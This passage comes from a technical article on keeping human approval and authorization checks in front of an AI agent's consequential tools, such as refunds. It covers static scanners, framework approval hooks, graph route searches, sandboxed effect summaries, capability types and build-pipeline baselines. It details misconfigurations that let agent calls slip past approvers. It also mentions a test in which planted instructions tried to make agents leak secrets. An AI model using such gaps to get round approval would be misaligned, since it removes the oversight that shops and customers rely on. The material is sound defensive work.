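    any use of gate other than gate.call and gate.schemas
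    any feature that finds or runs code by name, such as eval, exec, getattr or importlib
```

A search of the syntax tree can check all of it without recovering the registry, following tainted data or guessing what the model will do. If the scanner reports nothing, no other file names the payment module, and the rest of the shop's code can enter the gate only through `call`. Inside `gate.py`, one function pays refunds, and `call` runs it only after `may_refund` has returned true, so the check dominates the payment. A person can confirm this by reading fewer than 50 lines, and has to reread them only when the file changes.

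The rule would accept a version of `may_refund` that always returns true, and it can't verify that `user` comes from the login. It also covers only the shop's own files. The underscore in `_bank` marks it as private only by convention, so an installed package could still use the payment connection directly or replace `gate.call`. To prevent that, the shop could run the gate as a separate program under its own user account, so that the operating system stops the agent from reading the payment key.

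The list of forbidden modules is another weak point. If a developer adds a library that sends text messages, the scanner won't flag it until somebody adds it to the list. By the principle of fail-safe defaults, the shop should instead list the modules that other files may import and have the scanner report everything else. This produces more false alarms, but a developer can resolve each one by deciding once whether to allow the module.

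### What frameworks do with a tool that nobody configured

Many developers will use an agent framework's approval hooks instead of writing their own gate. The hooks differ in what happens to a tool that the developer forgot to configure.

| Framework | A tool with no approval setting | Where the setting is | What a static tool may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | runs | a table of tool names | a function that waives approval for some calls |
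| OpenAI's Agents SDK (Python) | runs | on the tool itself | the code that answers the approval request |
| Claude Agent SDK | denied, if the call needs approval | code, hooks and settings files | settings stored outside the repository |

According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a developer lists the tools that need review in a table called `interrupt_on`, and any tool without an entry is "auto-approved by default". An analyzer can compare this table with the tool registry if both are in the source code. Without that comparison, a developer who adds a tool such as `issue_refund` but forgets to list it in the table gets no warning. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes the same default for another popular framework.

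OpenAI's kit has a `needsApproval` setting in each tool's definition, where a simple search can find it, but the setting doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. The sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* prints the name of each order cancellation that needs approval and then approves it without asking anybody. This is teaching code, but a scanner that searched only for `needsApproval: true` would count the cancellation tool as guarded. The kit's automatic checks on user input can also mislead a scanner because they run only for the first agent in a chain, so they don't run again if a support agent hands the conversation to a refunds agent. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

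The Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the software behind Anthropic's coding agent, comes closest to refusing by default. According to Anthropic, the SDK's default mode denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own code allows it. Some calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, need no approval. Anthropic also notes that instructions in the prompt can't change these rules, because the program enforces them.

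A developer can still configure this gate wrongly. The SDK checks each call in six steps: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally `canUseTool`, a function the developer writes. Suppose the shop puts its ownership check in `canUseTool`, then adds `issue_refund` to the allowed tools to stop repeated prompts. The allow rule approves every refund at the fifth step, so the ownership check never runs. The TypeScript version prints a warning about this, but not for allow rules in settings files. The check would be safer in a `PreToolUse` hook, which runs at the first step and can refuse a call even in the mode that bypasses permissions. According to Anthropic, a call is refused if any hook refuses it.

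Other mistakes look like protection in the source. A rule written as `Write(path)` matches no call, because the SDK's rules about writing files must start with `Edit`. If a developer allows only `Read` but also turns on the bypass mode, the agent can still run shell commands. An analyzer could report both mistakes, but only if it encoded this framework's rules in detail.

There is some evidence that developers neglect the safeguards that frameworks offer. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 repositories for agents that can repeat costly actions without limit. The main frameworks all provide a limit, but some developers had left it out, set it badly or placed it outside the loop. The analyzer made 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. Less than 1% of the repositories had a confirmed fault, but the analyzer may have missed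 others, and a missing loop limit is a different mistake from a missing approval.

### Approving one call and running another

An approval protects the shop only if the call that runs is the one a person approved. In LangChain, a developer can write a function, `when`, that decides from a call's arguments whether the call needs review. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* warns that this function runs again when the agent resumes. If it then returns false, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop reviews refunds only for customers who have already had three that day. If a reviewer rejects such a refund the next morning, it would still go through, because the customer's count has returned to zero.

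LangGraph's `interrupt` function, which a developer can place anywhere in a step, pauses the agent by raising an error. If the surrounding code catches every error, the pause never happens, and the program may carry on to the payment. The version of `issue_refund` that logs a failed ownership check and pays anyway has the same fault. When the agent resumes after a pause, it repeats the step from the beginning, so a refund placed before the pause is issued twice. An analyzer can find both faults in the code of a single step without knowing the shop's policy.

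Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing AI models, doesn't run a tool call if an approver alters it in place and then approves it, according to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*. The approver has to return the changed version as a new call.

The shop's gate could similarly store the tool's name and exact arguments with each approval, and refuse the call if either has changed before it runs. It should also apply `may_refund` again then, because another employee may have refunded the order during the pause. LangChain likewise advises developers to look up prices, stock and policies again after a long wait.

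### Searching for a route around the approver

Some frameworks have developers write an agent as a graph of steps, which makes it easy to check where approvals happen. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from programs in four frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. To test whether every route to a sensitive tool includes a human approval, Agentproof deletes all the human-approval steps from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the sensitive tool, Agentproof prints the route that lacks an approval for the developer.

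The test takes almost no time to run on an agent already written in one of these frameworks. Agentproof's structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 steps, and the workflows in the evaluation had 5 to 12 steps. The test does not help with the shop's original agent, which is a plain loop.

There is little evidence that it works on real agents. The researchers wrote all 18 test workflows themselves. A simpler check, which looks only for an approval step somewhere in the workflow, flagged ten of them as having none. A workflow can pass this check even if one route avoids the approval step. The published precision is 75%, with one false alarm. This implies that only three of the ten reports were clearly right and that the researchers considered the other six arguable, since a low-risk workflow may not need a person's approval.

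To recognize the approval step in LangGraph programs, Agentproof looks for "human" in the step's name. It would miss a step called `manager_approval` and raise a false alarm. More seriously, it would probably accept a step called `notify_human` that sends a message without waiting for a reply.

Developers can also write rules about the order of steps, but these need care. One sample policy, for approving software releases, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. By the paper's definition, a workflow breaks this rule only if a second release happens before an approval. A workflow would pass if it released software before requesting approval, or if it released once and never requested approval. For payments, searching for a route around the approver is the better test.

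### Summaries of effects, with sandboxes

A client can't apply its own authorization checks to third-party tools without information about what those tools do. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Brown University that replaces a tool's description with a summary computed from its code. In the paper's example, a tool's description mentions only writing a file, but the tool also sends usage statistics over the network. Static analysis finds both effects, and the summary lists a file write and a network write.

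A summary can't show which file the tool will write to, because the path arrives with each call, so a client with only the summary must refuse every write or allow them all. The researchers have the tool's developer wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which receives its limits from the client with every call. A second analysis confirms that every effect has a sandbox and that the tool's code can't alter the limits. The shop's agent divides the work in the same way, using a simple analysis to prove that the guard is in place and the guard to check the actual arguments.

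The researchers tested three situations, each with one harmless and one harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. The summaries alone were right in five, and a single sandbox around the whole server was right in three, the same as with no protection. Six cases illustrate the idea but are too few to estimate how often it would fail, and the researchers supplied the correct policy for each case.

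The main drawback is that tool developers have to edit their code. For a remote server, the client also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code, and that proof requires special hardware. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript.

The analysis doesn't cover shell commands, databases or web services. The sandbox can restrict which web domains a tool contacts, but it doesn't distinguish between requests to the same domain, so it couldn't block a refund to the wrong customer while allowing one to the right customer.

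### Putting the permission in the type

In some programming languages, the compiler can check for missing guards, as a scanner does. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use an object. In a capability-based program, code can make a payment only if it holds the object that makes payments. In recent versions of Scala, a function's type can also record which capabilities the function uses. *LACUNA* (2026) describes such a type as a static whitelist of what the function may do. If a function makes a payment but its type doesn't include the payment capability, the program won't compile.

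*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to code that the model writes. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent submits short Scala programs instead of calling tools. The compiler checks each program before it runs, and programs can access files, commands and the network only through a library. Secret data comes in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities, so the agent can have a secret report summarized but can't send it anywhere.

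The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two models, and most trials included planted instructions to reveal secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Writing Scala hardly affected the models' ordinary work. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on simulated customer service when writing Scala than when making normal tool calls, and one did slightly worse at fixing software (41.7% against 43.3%).

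TACIT needed about 1,000 lines of Scala that any agent can share, plus a few hundred for each new set of tools. The feature that tracks capabilities is still experimental. Once the agent starts an outside command, the compiler's guarantee no longer applies, and the list of permitted commands is the only protection left.

These types control which code may act, but not on whose behalf. For example, the customer-service tool `cancelReservation` in the tests takes a reservation number as plain text. Its type doesn't record who made the reservation, so the program still has to check ownership when it runs. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to group capabilities into kinds and exclude a whole kind from a type. A shop could use this to declare that a function may do anything except make payments.

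### Blocking a change before it ships

A company can run the rule for `gate.py` in its build pipeline, the automatic steps that test each code change before the company accepts it. The developer gets the warning during code review, when people tend to act on it. An older agent's code may break the rule in dozens of places when the rule first runs. The team can save those findings as a baseline and block only changes that add new findings.

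The baseline should identify each finding by its tool and action together, so that a new entry in the registry counts as a new finding. If it uses line numbers, inserting a blank line makes an old finding look new. If it uses only the payment call, the scanner won't report an old, staff-only `issue_refund` when a developer later makes it available to the model. Old unguarded payments shouldn't be on the baseline at all, since they are as dangerous as new ones. If an agent has only a handful of consequential tools, the team can fix them immediately.

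Some findings are deliberate, such as a test that builds a fake payment system. The team can record these in a file:

```yaml
- file: tests/fake_payments.py
  finding: mentions payments outside gate.py
  reason: replaces the payment system during tests
  owner: payments team
  review_by: 2027-03-01
```

Someone other than the author of a change should have to approve edits to this file and to `gate.py`, because otherwise a developer whose change is blocked can add an exception. The pipeline needs the same protection. Xavier and colleagues assume that an attacker may be able to alter an agent's workflow but not the pipeline that runs Agentproof. Once an exception's review date has passed, the build should fail until the owner renews or removes the exception.

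The pipeline checks only what is in the repository, so the build will still pass if an operator turns on a bypass mode in a settings file on the live server. The team can catch some of these cases by starting the agent with its production settings and a fake payment system, then attempting a refund that the gate should block.

The Amazon Web Services page *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* lists relying only on rule-based static analysis as a common mistake, because rules that match known flaws miss problems such as broken access control when one agent delegates to another. It recommends using AI to scan designs, code changes and running applications, and sending each finding to the team responsible. The page also promotes Amazon's own scanner and offers no measurements.

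The warning fits the poor results of standard rules on OpenClaw, but it applies less to a rule about where payments may occur. That rule doesn't depend on a catalogue of known flaws, because it reports any departure from the shop's chosen layout. It can't determine whether `may_refund` is correct, but an AI scanner could help with that. With the gate in place, the scanner would have to compare two lines of code with the shop's written refund policy instead of searching a whole repository for a check that may not exist.
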